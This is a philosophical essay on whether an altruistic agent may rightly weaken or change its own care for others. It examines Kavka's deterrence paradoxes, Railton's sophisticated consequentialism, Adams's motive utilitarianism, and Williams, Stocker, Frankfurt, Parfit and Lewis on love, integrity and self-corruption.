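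| What the defender does | Chance of attack | Harm if the attack comes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Bluffs badly | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Bluffs well | 1.5% | 50 | 0.75 |
| Really prefers retaliation | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The real preference is far better than a bad bluff. The good bluff is more likely to fail than the real preference, but it is still slightly better, because a defender whose bluff fails does not retaliate. With these harms, changing oneself is worthwhile only if it makes an attack less than half as likely as it would be with a bluff. This limits Kavka's advice to bluff and attempt self-corruption at the same time. If the bluff is good enough, the defender would be better off if the attempt at self-corruption failed.

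Kavka himself says bluffing is usually promising, so few real situations meet his four conditions. The exceptions are likely to involve a defender who lies badly, a group that must decide collectively, or a shrewd opponent who knows the defender well. He thinks nuclear deterrence may be an exception, because writers on strategy often say it works only if the defending nation really intends to retaliate.

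Everyday bargains sometimes resemble these exceptions. Suppose a man always pays his brother's debts. The brother has known him since childhood and can probably tell when he is bluffing. But no catastrophe is at stake, so Kavka's moral premise does not apply. The man will also act on his weaker concern much more often than the nation would act on its intention to retaliate, since the nation never retaliates if deterrence works. If he lowers his care weight for his brother, he will stop paying the debts, but he will also do less when his brother falls ill through no fault of his own.

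To defend such a change, the man needs the broader consequentialist premise that good results can justify a change of motive even when the stakes are modest. He then has to count every later choice that the change affects, as Clare would have to do with her love for her child. He should also consider who will hear about it. Parfit grants that governments should not give in to threats like the blackmailer's, because giving in would expose them to more threats. An altruist known for changing its values under pressure would be exposed to more threats too.

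The moral premise is also open to dispute. Kavka acknowledges that people can escape some or all of his paradoxes by holding that it is always wrong to intend what is wrong or to make oneself less virtuous. MacIntosh adds that an agent that cares most about keeping its own virtue does not face the dilemma, because corrupting itself would not serve its preferences. But an altruist that cares only about how others fare cannot refuse to change for this reason, because a change that would do the most good serves what it cares about.

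### People who are already partly corrupt

Kavka's argument also applies to people who already have the bad disposition. Suppose raiders leave a village alone because its headman is vindictive and would burn their homes, with their families inside, if they attacked. He begins to dislike what he is and thinks about changing. Kavka's argument implies that it would be wrong for him to reform if the raiders would find out and attack. Kavka suggests that the nuclear powers may be in this position.

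This is more disturbing than the advice to a good person, because it could apply to anyone whose cruelty happens to be useful. However, unlike a gentle man in his place, the headman already has a reputation for taking revenge, so he may be able to reform quietly and let that reputation protect the village. Reforming would be wrong only if the raiders were likely to notice.

The headman is also badly placed to decide whether the village still needs him to be vindictive. A good person who considers becoming corrupt makes the decision while still caring properly about everyone it affects. The headman's flaw is that he gives too little weight to the raiders' children, so he will underestimate the harm of staying as he is. He should ask someone who cares about the children on both sides.

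## The view that only the workings of care should change, not the concern itself

The vindictive headman is a poor judge of whether to reform because he judges by the same concern that is at fault. An altruist that deliberately weakened its concern for others would have the same problem when deciding whether to restore it. Supporters of a third view would therefore keep terminal concern fixed and allow changes only to how it is implemented.

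Defenders of this view claim that most of the changes worth making to one's own care affect only how it works. A hospice nurse who wants to last in her job needs to grieve less, but she doesn't need to lose interest in whether her patients are comfortable. In rare cases like Kavka's, the benefit comes only if the concern itself really changes, so an altruist who follows this view has to forgo that benefit.

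### Two husbands

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, compares two husbands who both seem devoted. One of them, John, feels real affection for his wife, Anne, but he explains his devotion by saying that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because his reasons do not directly include the fact that she is Anne.

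Juan says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. A friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, though he accepts that he can't always put his family first.

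So Juan can defend his marriage on moral grounds, but those grounds are not his usual reason for looking after Linda. Railton says that Juan's motives meet a counterfactual condition: he does not ordinarily act in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought his own was not morally defensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), who criticise the idea, describe the moral commitment as a disposition that governs Juan's relationships rather than a motive within them.

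Railton argues that Juan can love Linda for her own sake even if his love depends on a moral condition, because loving someone for her own sake doesn't require always putting her first. People love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, though at most one of them can come first in a conflict. Railton also describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. After a coach advises him to think less about results and more about the game, he comes to love playing for its own sake, and he plays better. His love of the game is real even though he would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked, and he doesn't need to hide from himself that he still wants to win.

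Juan may be what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who is committed to living the life with the best results but not to any particular way of making decisions. Such a person will often get better results by not weighing consequences. In an emergency there may be no time to weigh them. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentration may lose concentration.

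Habits like these sometimes lead to the wrong act. Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows he could have sent the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and we can suppose he knows this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may still have the best character available to him. If he were the sort of man who would stay home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good in the end.

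The conclusion is close to the one Parfit reaches about Clare, who helps her own child when a stranger needs her more. Railton's counterfactual condition also helps explain how a person can keep a wider concern while not thinking about it.

But Railton does not guarantee that the concern itself will survive. He imagines a demon that punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton's theory therefore permits changes to the concern itself, and an altruist who wants to rule them out needs a further argument.

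The best argument for this view is that people are often wrong about what changing themselves will do. If a surgeon makes herself calmer and her patients do worse, she will want to undo the change as long as she still cares how they do, but she may not bother if she has also made herself care less. This is a strong reason to keep one's concern fixed in ordinary life, where most such changes are guesses. It is much weaker when the stakes are enormous and the agent can be sure that only a real loss of concern will help.

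### Choosing rules and judging motives

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), separates two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules, such as keeping their promises, without working out the consequences each time. At the critical level, they choose and revise those rules by asking what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Juan's condition concerns whether he would change his ways, and Hare's division can help him decide when to think about that. He will probably think about it better on a quiet evening than when Linda is crying on the phone.

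Suppose a grown daughter asks her father to pay her debts on ten occasions. On two of them, the money would do her 30 units of good each time. On the other eight, it would do her 10 units of harm each time, because she would put off looking for work. A father with perfect judgement would pay only twice, for a total of 60 units of good. But this father finds her hard to refuse. If he decided case by case, he would pay on both of the good occasions and seven of the bad ones, for a total of 60 − 70 = −10. If he never pays, the total is 0. Never paying is therefore better for her than relying on his judgement, although she misses out on 30 units of good on each of the two good occasions.

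When he reviews the rule at the critical level, he may find a better one. If both good occasions follow an illness, and she cannot easily fake being ill, a rule with an exception for illness would secure the whole 60. He has a reason to look for that exception only because he still wants her to do well.

Hare's levels concern rules, but an altruist may also need to know which desires to have. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) examines the theory that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility, which Adams treats as contributing more to human happiness. A motive's utility depends on more than the acts it leads to. In Adams's example, an art lover named Jack plans to spend a morning at Chartres cathedral but stays all day. As a result he will miss dinner, spend hours driving in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed.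 Towards the end he is looking at carvings he does not much enjoy, and he knows that leaving would be better on the whole. But if he had cared enough about the best overall result to leave, he would probably have enjoyed the entire cathedral less. His stronger interest in seeing the cathedral is the best motive for him to have, even though it leads him to do several things that are wrong by the standard of utility.

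Suppose Jack used to be over-conscientious and sensibly trained himself to be more carefree. In Adams's view, his dawdling is still a choice of its own, not just part of that earlier decision. A person who has jumped from a burning building cannot choose not to hit the ground, but Jack can still walk away from the carvings. The father can also still choose otherwise, so he is responsible for each refusal even if he had good reason to adopt the rule.

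Adams also insists that motive utilitarianism is about the motives people have, not the ones they try to have. He gives the example of Martha, whose desire to maximise utility completely dominates her. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she had other strong interests, and she tries hard to develop some, but she always fails. Another woman, Mary, has had such interests all her life. Martha has acted as well as she could, yet a motive utilitarian has reason to say that she has lived less well than Mary. A nurse who tries to be calmer and fails is in Martha's position, since her patients gain little from the attempt.

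But motive utilitarianism gives no special protection to concern for others. Adams points out that an industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than a kinder motive would, yet we still want to call it the worse motive. He doubts that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct. An altruist can use the theory to judge its feelings and habits without using it to decide whether to keep caring at all.

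Adams's description of the most useful kind of conscience suggests that the altruist should keep a strong concern not to do anything seriously harmful or fall into a bad state of motivation, but need not worry about every small loss of utility.

### Three tests

Because a fall in the care weight does not reveal whether concern or its implementation has changed, it helps to ask three questions about an agent that has changed itself:

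1. Restoration: would it restore the old motive if that became better for others?
2. Private ranking: does it rank outcomes for others as before when nobody is watching and nothing strategic is at stake?
3. Regret: does it still regret what it fails to prevent?

The restoration test applies Railton's counterfactual condition to a single self-edit. An agent passes if it would try to restore the motive, whether or not it would succeed. Railton says that people can only attempt to meet his condition. The private ranking test excludes the wish to look good and the wish to influence somebody, both of which can make behaviour a bad guide to concern. The regret test is useful when the agent could not have helped, because then its choices reveal nothing about its concern. Regret here means wishing that things had gone better for the other person. It need not be painful, because otherwise anyone who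 had made their feelings less intense would automatically fail.

Juan is a hard case for the private ranking test. Suppose he once cared equally about everyone and then deliberately cultivated his love for Linda. He still judges that the well would do more good than the trip, and he would be glad if somebody else paid for the well. But he no longer chooses as he once did, even in private. His love for Linda is a terminal concern, so it is not merely a way of implementing his concern for everyone.

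*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, contrasts Railton's approach with a "subsumption strategy", which treats direct concern for particular people as already part of utilitarian motivation. On this view, caring about everybody includes caring about Linda for her own sake. That answers the complaint that John is cold, but it does not explain why Juan takes the extra trip, since equal concern for the villagers would lead him to pay for the well instead. Someone who thinks an altruist's concern should never change would have to object to Juan changing his own motives, which seems absurd. It is more sensible to let an altruist add a love like Juan's as long as he would still reconsider his life for the sake of everyone else.

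### A surgeon, a father and a defender

In a footnote, Kavka says that opponents of self-corruption might make an exception when only a person's feelings change, and not their acts or dispositions to act. His example, which he credits to Robert Adams, is a doctor who suppresses normal sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain in order to treat them more effectively.

Suppose the doctor is a surgeon who treats burns. Cleaning the wounds hurts no matter how she does it, and she used to hesitate whenever a patient cried out, which made the procedure take longer. She trains herself not to react to the cries.

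Years later she moves to a hospice, where patients want company more than speed. She sees that her manner upsets them and works to get her old responsiveness back, so she passes the restoration test. To test her private ranking, suppose she has to choose between a dressing that would save her ten minutes and one that would spare the patient an hour of pain, and nobody will ever check. She picks the second, as she would have before. When a patient dies of an infection, she does not cry, but she wishes he had lived, and she rereads his notes to see whether an earlier graft would have saved him.

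The doctor would begin to fail if the change spread beyond her feelings to her dispositions to act. Kavka's example concerns pain that nobody can avoid, so the exception would no longer cover her if she also became slow to order painkillers for pain she could relieve. It is for psychologists to determine whether doctors who feel less treat people better, and whether suppressing a feeling gradually changes what a person values.

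The father who will not pay his daughter's debts has changed his rule for deciding when to help, but he may feel as much for her as ever. The rule is most useful to a father who finds it painful to refuse. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, observes that a person may resist the urge to help a child out of concern, knowing that children need to learn to look after themselves. Railton similarly thinks that strong affection can stop people from seeing what someone needs, and that some distance may be part of genuine affection.

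The father passes the restoration test if he would drop the rule on learning that it had led his daughter to borrow from a loan shark instead of finding work. His private ranking is harder to test, because almost anything he does with money may affect what she expects from him next time. So suppose that a distant cousin leaves her enough to clear her debts, and that this will not change how she borrows in future. If he is glad, he still prefers her to be solvent. If he is disappointed that she avoided hardship, he has started to want her to suffer, and the rule is no longer just a way of helping her. He passes the regret test if, when she has to sell her piano to pay the rent, he wishes he could have helped without making matters worse.

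The defender who acquires a desire for revenge in order to prevent an attack changes his concern itself, not only its workings. In MacIntosh's example, an attack does 50 units of harm, and an attack followed by retaliation does 100. Before the change, the defender preferred the outcome with 50. If the attack comes anyway, he now prefers the one with 100, even when nobody is watching and no one is left to deter. He can't explain this preference as strategy, so his ranking of outcomes for others has changed.

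On restoration, he most wants to keep the desire just after an attack, when giving it up would help others most by saving millions of lives. He may look better if the rival disarms, because he might then gladly give up a desire that no longer protects anyone.

The result of the regret test depends on how far the change has gone. A defender as vengeful as the one Kavka describes might not regret the innocent deaths. One who had changed less might regret them but retaliate anyway, because his remaining concern would be too weak to stop him.

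Schmidtz's account of altruism helps explain how the defender differs from the surgeon and the father. He points out that one reason can lead a person to adopt a disposition to act for another reason, as when someone worried about their health learns to like vegetables. Whether the later acts are altruistic depends on the person's reason for doing them, not on their reason for adopting the disposition. The defender adopts his desire out of concern for others, but when he retaliates, he acts out of revenge. The surgeon still acts out of concern for the patient, and the father out of concern for his daughter.

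The tests show whether the agent's concern has survived, not whether the agent did right. A defender could leave his own values unchanged and hand the retaliation to a machine he cannot switch off. He could pass all three tests while its missiles were in the air, but his regret would not help the people under them.

### Concern that never shows

The main difficulty for this view is that it may let people claim to care when nothing in their lives supports the claim. Suppose a woman trains herself to feel nothing for her brother, adopts a rule never to help him, and never reviews the rule. She says that deep down she still wants him to do well. If this concern never affects what she feels or chooses, it is hard to see why it should count as concern.

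Part of the answer is that concern is a disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but only because it would break if someone dropped it. In the same way, the woman can care about her brother without ever helping him, but whatever she says, she cares only if in some circumstances she would help him, or at least wish that she could. An altruist may therefore weaken its feelings or bind itself by rules, but it cannot remove every feeling and every readiness to act and still keep its concern intact.

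People seem able to care without much feeling. Schmidtz quotes the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. It is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if knowing this does not make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. The surgeon who has lost her sympathy could still be committed in this sense.

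However, Schmidtz identifies sympathy with concern for others and treats commitment as adherence to principles, so a critic could say that the surgeon has swapped her concern for a set of professional principles. Her reaction to outcomes that do not depend on her own conduct would test this. If she is pleased to hear that a former patient has recovered at another hospital under another doctor, she wants the patient to be well, since the recovery should not matter to her if she only wants to follow the principles of her profession.

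This explains what concern is, but people may still be wrong about whether they have it. The woman may sincerely believe she would rush to her brother if he had cancer, and then find some reason to stay at home. The surgeon may also be wrong to believe she would recover her sympathy if her patients needed it. It is safer to try a change for a while and practise reversing it than to rely on a prediction about a situation that may never come up.

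Feeling and concern may also be harder to separate than this view requires. Railton rejects the idea that people are naturally divided into a thinking half and a feeling half. He suggests that affection includes characteristic ways of thinking and perceiving, and that part of what seems wrong with John is that his affection for Anne has become a mere feeling. If so, a surgeon who has reduced her sympathy may want a patient to be well just as much as before but fail to notice that he is frightened.

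### Wrong acts that nobody should blame

Juan's extra trip resembles what Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a critical notice of Parfit's book, objects that this idea leaves the word "wrong" with too little meaning. A good motive may reduce blame. But if someone is fully responsible for an act, and neither blame nor remorse is appropriate, it is unclear what we add by calling the act morally wrong. A consequentialist could answer that we mean only that another act would have better served the ends of morality. Adams replies that this makes the consequentialist account of wrongness true by definition, and that the definition is implausible.

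Adams also objects to Parfit's view that a moral theory could be true even if people ought to stop believing it. According to Adams, part of what we mean by calling a kind of conduct wrong is that people should in general publicly discourage it as wrong. A finding in nuclear physics can be true and too dangerous to publish, because the finding is not about whether to publish it. On his view, a claim that some conduct is wrong differs because it is partly about what people should say in public.

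Railton had already argued that a publicity requirement begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts the teaching of a moral theory from being judged by its consequences. This argument does not fully answer Adams, who appeals to the meaning of moral words rather than the benefits of openness.

Railton has a better reply on blame. When he says that Juan's trip was not right, he means only that it was not the best act available. He allows that it may have had a good deal of merit, and whether to blame Juan is a separate question. According to *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, consequentialists of the period generally agreed that motives make no difference to whether an act is right. They therefore needed some other way to acknowledge a good motive, and withholding blame is an obvious one.

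Adams could fairly answer that "not the very best" is a much weaker criticism than "morally wrong". In his earlier paper he suggested limiting duty to the acts that the most useful kind of conscience would require. Juan's trip might not be wrong by that standard. Railton rejects this proposal because such a conscience may occasionally require an act that does not have the best results.

An altruist doesn't have to settle what "wrong" means. The villagers went without a well, which was bad for them, and Juan wishes they had got one. That regret is enough to pass the regret test, even if he doesn't reproach himself. Adams's criticism is therefore a serious problem for Parfit's claim that an act can be wrong and yet call for no remorse, but it does not show that Juan has stopped caring about the villagers.

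But regret may not always be enough. Adams wondered in 1976 whether it might sometimes be best to be unable to sacrifice a friend's happiness, even when an important duty requires it. If so, he thought, a person who failed in the duty should feel guilty, and a person who could carry it out should be ashamed of their motivation. A father whose rule led to his daughter losing her home might owe her an apology, even if he would adopt the same rule again.

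## The view that real care cannot be traded away

Juan would try to lead a different life if he thought his own was not morally defensible. Railton counts this in Juan's favour, but Linda might not. If Juan would stop loving her once he could do more good by living differently, she may wonder how much he loves her now.

Supporters of a fourth view share her doubt. They hold that an agent who would weaken its care if offered enough in return never fully cared. Their claim is about the agent before any change, so it applies even to an agent who would accept such an offer but never receives one.

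How plausible this is depends on the price. Suppose a rich eccentric wants the retired man to take a pill that would end his concern for the neighbour he drives to dialysis. In return, the eccentric might offer:

- a cruise for the man himself
- dialysis for ten strangers who cannot afford it
- a kidney transplant for the neighbour.

If the man takes the pill to get the cruise, he evidently did not care much about her. If he takes it to get her the transplant, he seems to care about her a lot, since he gives up something he values to make her well. The offer to treat ten strangers is harder to judge, because he would give up his concern for one person to help others. The main arguments for the fourth view are about choices like this.

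### One thought too many

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might justify his saving her by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that she might have hoped his motive would simply be that she was his wife. If he also needs to think that saving her is permissible, he has "one thought too many".

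The extra thought may be true and take no time, but it is unwelcome because it suggests that he would have left her to drown if he had concluded otherwise. Williams accepts that deep attachments can conflict with impartial morality. But he thinks that without them people would not have enough in their lives to make them want to go on living, let alone care about being moral.

By this standard, the man with the car goes wrong as soon as he compares his neighbour with the ten strangers. However, the timing of such a thought matters. A wife would be hurt to learn that her husband had consulted a moral principle while she was struggling in the water. The same couple could spend an evening arguing about whether people may favour their own families without loving each other any less. Juan does his moral thinking on evenings like that, so Williams's example does not count against him unless there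 is also something wrong with the condition on his love.

### A split between motives and reasons

Stocker (1976), in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories*, objects to a life like Juan's as a whole. He argues that people need harmony between what motivates them and what they think is valuable, and that modern ethical theories make this harmony impossible. By "schizophrenia" he means a split between motives and reasons.

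In his best-known example, as retold in *Virtue ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), a patient thanks a friend for visiting him in hospital, and she answers that it was nothing, since morality obviously required it. She did what she should have done, but the patient probably thought she had come because she wanted to see him.

Stocker develops the argument with an egoist who values only his own pleasure. Love is a great source of pleasure, so the egoist has reason to want it. But loving a woman involves caring about her for her own sake, and he cares only about the pleasure she gives him. Anything else that gave him as much pleasure could replace her. A utilitarian who treats a friend as a source of pleasure for the world has the same problem. Counting love itself as a good to maximise doesn't solve it, because anyone else who brought about as much love could replace the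 friend.

The egoist might escape by making himself forget his egoism and love the woman for her own sake. Stocker wonders whether he would then need a mental alarm clock to wake him now and then to check whether love was giving him enough pleasure. Stocker allows that such a life may be possible but doubts that it would be satisfying, since it is hard enough to hide part of one's personality from other people without also hiding it from oneself.

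An altruist who changes only how its care works must, like the egoist, be ready to change again, since others may come to need its old feelings. Whether this readiness is objectionable depends on what would prompt the change. The egoist would change when he is not getting enough out of the relationship. The burns surgeon who trained herself not to react to cries would change when her patients need more sympathy, and they have no reason to resent that. Juan would change when people other than Linda need him more, so Linda has more reason to object than the surgeon's patients do.

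Woodcock (2010) argues that the split need not be as disruptive as Stocker's name for it suggests, although he agrees that balancing broad moral obligations with authentic personal motives is a real psychological challenge. Stocker does not think harmony is always best. He notes that Eichmann's victims would have been far better off if Eichmann had not been motivated to do what he thought he should. He also says that people can feed the sick well whatever their motives.

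The argument is therefore much stronger for friends than for strangers. A friend's hospital visit is valuable largely because of why the friend came. A stranger who needs a ride to dialysis mainly needs to get there, and a driver who came out of duty would still help her a great deal.

### Friendship with a condition attached

Cocking and Oakley (1995) grant that a sophisticated consequentialist like Juan can act out of real affection, but they object that he would end the relationship if another way of living had better results. They argue that a relationship on those terms is not a true friendship, however warm his motives are from day to day.

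A young lawyer might spend every Friday evening with a senior colleague, enjoy her company and never think about his career while they are together, but still be ready to drop her as soon as she lost her influence. Most of us would say he was never really her friend. Cocking and Oakley claim the same is true of someone who would end the relationship once it stopped serving the good of the world.

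Suppose Juan's marriage to Linda does 100 units of good, counting its effects on everyone, and another life open to him would do 101. If he is strictly committed to living the life with the best results, he must be ready to leave her for one more unit. Linda could reasonably object to this even if he never thinks about charity when they are together.

Defenders of Railton can reply that ordinary love has conditions too. A woman may leave her husband when she learns that he has been robbing pensioners, and nobody concludes that she never loved him. But she leaves because of what her husband has done, whereas Juan would leave for a reason unrelated to Linda, such as a drought in another country.

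A better reply is that being ready to leave for a slightly better outcome would damage the marriage, so Juan would do more good by becoming someone who would not leave so easily. But then he must sometimes stay when leaving would be better. Linda is more secure when Juan's way of life depends less on whether it is best for everyone.

Cocking and Oakley are right that someone who would leave a partner for a trifling gain does not love them, but it is much less clear that the same is true of someone who would leave to prevent a catastrophe. If one husband would let a city burn rather than leave his wife, and another would leave his wife to save the city, few people would conclude that only the first loves his wife.

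### What a loving person cannot will

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests that a person who truly loved somebody would be unable to take the eccentric's pill. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he describes "volitional necessity", in which people who care deeply about something may find that they cannot bring themselves to do certain things, although they have the strength and the opportunity. Unlike an addict, who may hate the craving he cannot resist, these people do not want to be able to act otherwise, because the limit comes from what they care about.

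Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't. She learns something about how much she cares, even though she has found no flaw in her reasoning.

If the man with the car can take the pill, then on this account he did not love his neighbour the way the mother loves her child. But an inability to let go is not always good for the person one loves. The adoption might have been best for the child, and another mother who went through with it might have loved her child just as much. Frankfurt elsewhere describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of the loved one. Someone with that concern has a strong reason to take the pill if it is the only way to get the neighbour her transplant.

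People can also bring about a result they find unthinkable through steps they are willing to take. A man who could never decide to stop caring about his neighbour might still move away, find new friends and stop opening her letters. This is closer to how Kavka expects a good defender to corrupt himself, by starting a process that will change him.

### Reasons to care and reasons to want to care

If the man's doctor tells him that worry is damaging his heart, the man has a reason to want to worry less about his neighbour. But his health does not affect how much her suffering matters, so the benefit of caring less is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she is less important.

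A distinction from Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* can make this precise. Object-given reasons to want something come from facts about the thing itself, while state-given reasons come from facts about wanting it. The table applies both to the man's desire that his neighbour should recover.

| | Good in itself | Good because of its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given: about her recovery | She would no longer suffer | She could look after her grandson again |
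| State-given: about his wanting it | It is good that he feels for her | His sympathy comforts her |

The doctor's warning is a state-given reason against the desire, because it concerns an effect of having the desire. Parfit thinks we should regard state-given reasons as reasons to want to have a desire, or to try to have it. He imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. Wanting to be tortured might be better for him, because he could then look forward to it happily. It could therefore be rational for him to give himself this desire if he were able to, but it would still be irrational to want torture for its own sake.

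All three of the eccentric's offers provide state-given reasons. Even the transplant gives the man a reason to want to lose his concern for her, not a reason to be indifferent to her. If he took the pill and came to think that her suffering did not matter, he would be wrong, however good his reason for taking it.

The idea that nobody can trade real care away is right in that no bargain can make the neighbour matter less. But it does not follow that the altruist should refuse the bargain. A reason to want his care to change can also be an excellent reason to change it, as when the change would save her life.

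The argument also depends on a disputed theory. Parfit says that the most widely accepted theories derive all practical reasons from what people now want, or would want after informed deliberation. If those theories are correct, her suffering gives nobody a reason to want it to end for its own sake. A man who has stopped caring may then be unkind without overlooking any reason. Parfit rejects these theories because they trace every reason back to desires that, by their own account, we have no reason to have.

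The argument also does not settle how large a care weight should be. Parfit notes that most theories of the kind he favours do not require people to be impartial. A man who lowers the weight he gives his neighbour from 0.75 to 0.5 may therefore give her reasonable consideration both before and after. But if he lowers it to zero, he ignores a reason he still has.

### Whether it can be right to sacrifice one's integrity

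In a 1972 essay on the morality of war, Thomas Nagel argues that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity. If the sacrifice were justified, the person making it would be doing the right thing and so would keep their integrity. On this view, an altruist who rightly weakened its care would not have sacrificed any virtue.

Kavka replies that people can lose their virtue either by doing something wrong or by starting a process that later makes them worse. Nagel is right that the same act cannot be both wrong and justified, but starting such a process may be justified even though it leaves the person less virtuous. In an example that Kavka credits to Donald Regan, a villain will kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. The man may do right on Monday by enrolling in a course that makes him cruel by Friday.

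This shows that Nagel's charge of incoherence fails, but not that people should be comfortable with the result. Kavka observes that we usually treat protecting our own virtue as a duty that covers all the rest, rather than one to be weighed against them, since somebody who loses their virtue will probably neglect their other duties too. This gives an altruist a practical reason to be very reluctant to weaken or change its care, because everyone it would have helped later stands to lose.

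### Three people who could prevent a disaster

To show how mixed our reactions are, Kavka describes three people, each of whom could prevent a disaster by corrupting himself:

- One refuses to try, and the disaster happens.
- One succeeds and prevents the disaster.
- One tries his best, reluctantly but sincerely, and fails to change.

Kavka expects us to respect the man who refuses but to suspect that he cares too much about his own purity and too little about other people. We admire the man who succeeds for what he gave up, but we dislike what he has become and may wonder whether he was ever entirely good. We are inclined to admire most the man who tries and fails, because he was willing to make the sacrifice but his virtue was too deep to lose.

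Readers can ask which of the three they would most like to have as a friend, and which they would want in charge if their own children were in danger. Many would befriend the man who fails but put the man who succeeds in charge. If so, they are judging the friend by character and the protector by results, and better character does not always lead to better results.

The doubt about the man who succeeds applies the fourth view to one person. It is reasonable if he changed quickly by telling himself a few convenient stories, because real virtue should have made that difficult. But if he took a drug that would make anyone cruel, his becoming cruel is no evidence of what he was like before.

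Kroon (1996) makes a similar point about dispositions in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. He argues that a fully rational and moral person could intend to retaliate to deter an attack. On his account, a person can be rational now even though she would behave irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease.

Kroon also imagines a woman called Smith, who knows that a certain injury would make her psychotic and that this would be disastrous for whoever injured her. She turns down a cure because the danger keeps her enemies away. She has deliberately arranged to act irrationally if they injure her, but she seems perfectly rational. Kroon admits that Smith differs from someone who intends to retaliate, because she does not intend her psychotic behaviour.

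Smith is a better model for an altruist who would lose its concern only through the eccentric's pill. Such an altruist may care as much as anyone until the pill works, after which the comparison no longer helps because the concern is gone.

### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Someone who refuses to do something terrible is often accused of moral self-indulgence, because he avoids doing wrong himself while other people suffer as a result. In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Williams replies that the refusal alone does not justify this criticism. A person is morally self-indulgent if he acts out of concern for his own virtue when he should be concerned for the people his action affects. Someone can also be generous in a self-indulgent way, if he gives mainly so that he can think of himself as generous.

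Williams adds that integrity is not a motive. People who have it act on what they care about most deeply and need not think about their integrity. If Kavka's man refuses because he cannot bear to become a danger to innocent children, he is thinking about the children. The charge is much more plausible if he refuses because he could not stand to be "that sort of man".

This defends the man's character well but does not fully justify his decision. The people who die in the disaster could complain that he let them die, even if he never thought about his own purity. He needs to explain why the danger to the people he might later harm outweighed the danger to those in the disaster.

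### The devil's bargain

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thinks we do not need a single verdict on someone who becomes worse for a good purpose. He agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Forming the intention and carrying it out are different acts, so we can consistently judge them differently. The person who forms the intention may then be a mixture of good and evil, since he does his best to protect his country and is also prepared to massacre innocent people. Lewis says only a last judgment, which had to send the whole man to heaven or hell, would need a single verdict on him.

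A man who deliberately made himself evil is an even simpler case, because he was good first and evil afterwards. Lewis finds such a conversion artificial. He thinks a person would more likely just stop trying to improve, with good and evil mixed in him all along.

Lewis compares self-corruption with a puzzle for Christians. The Devil offers to save seven people who would otherwise have little chance of salvation, in return for your soul. If you accept, you make the greatest sacrifice there could be. But you also become a hater of God, as despicable as any other damned soul, so you don't suffer in hell with a pure heart. One possible answer is that you are first a hero and then damned, which matches what Lewis says about self-corruption. But he thinks Christians should instead reject the case as bogus, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell souls.

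If we accept the case anyway, the seller's heroism and later wickedness don't settle whether he fully loved God before the sale. He gave up that love for seven other people, so he evidently did not put it above everything else. But if full love had to come above everything else, nobody could fully love two people, because each love might have to give way to the other. An altruist's position is easier to defend than the seller's when the people it stops caring about are the ones who benefit, because its willingness to give up that care for them is evidence of how much it cared.

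The lack of a single verdict also matters less in practice. The man's past sacrifice may deserve his neighbour's gratitude, but whether she should still rely on him after he has taken the pill depends on what he will do now, such as whether he would take her to hospital.

Lewis thinks that real nuclear deterrence is not the paradoxical devil's bargain that philosophers describe. He argues that after an attack, no commander could know that vengeance was the only thing left to achieve. An intention to strike back only if, and only as far as, it was right would be enough to deter an enemy. If he is correct, the people who guard the missiles can protect their country without becoming morally worse.

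## The view that commitments make weaker care unnecessary

Supporters of a fifth view hold that whatever an altruist could gain by caring less, it can gain by committing itself to act in a certain way. For example, if a man always pays his brother's debts and the brother has stopped looking for work as a result, the man needs a way to stop paying, but he doesn't need to stop caring whether his brother has enough to eat.

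Bostrom remarks that an agent can act as if it had an altruistic goal without adopting it. This points towards the view that commitments make weaker care unnecessary, because an altruist can likewise act as if it cared less than it does. A man with a care weight of 0.75 can refuse to share with his brother, as a man with a weight of 0.25 would, although he would rather share. But his brother knows him and expects him to give way, so he needs a commitment that his brother will believe.

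### Contracts, reputations and delegates

In Miller and colleagues' game, Alice plays Nice only if she can rely on the agent's promise of a reward. Suppose Nice is worth 10 to the agent and the reward costs it 4. An agent that came to hate breaking its word would end up with 6. An agent that kept its old goals but signed a contract fining it 5 for not paying would also end up with 6. Any fine above 4 is enough if a court will enforce it and Alice knows this.

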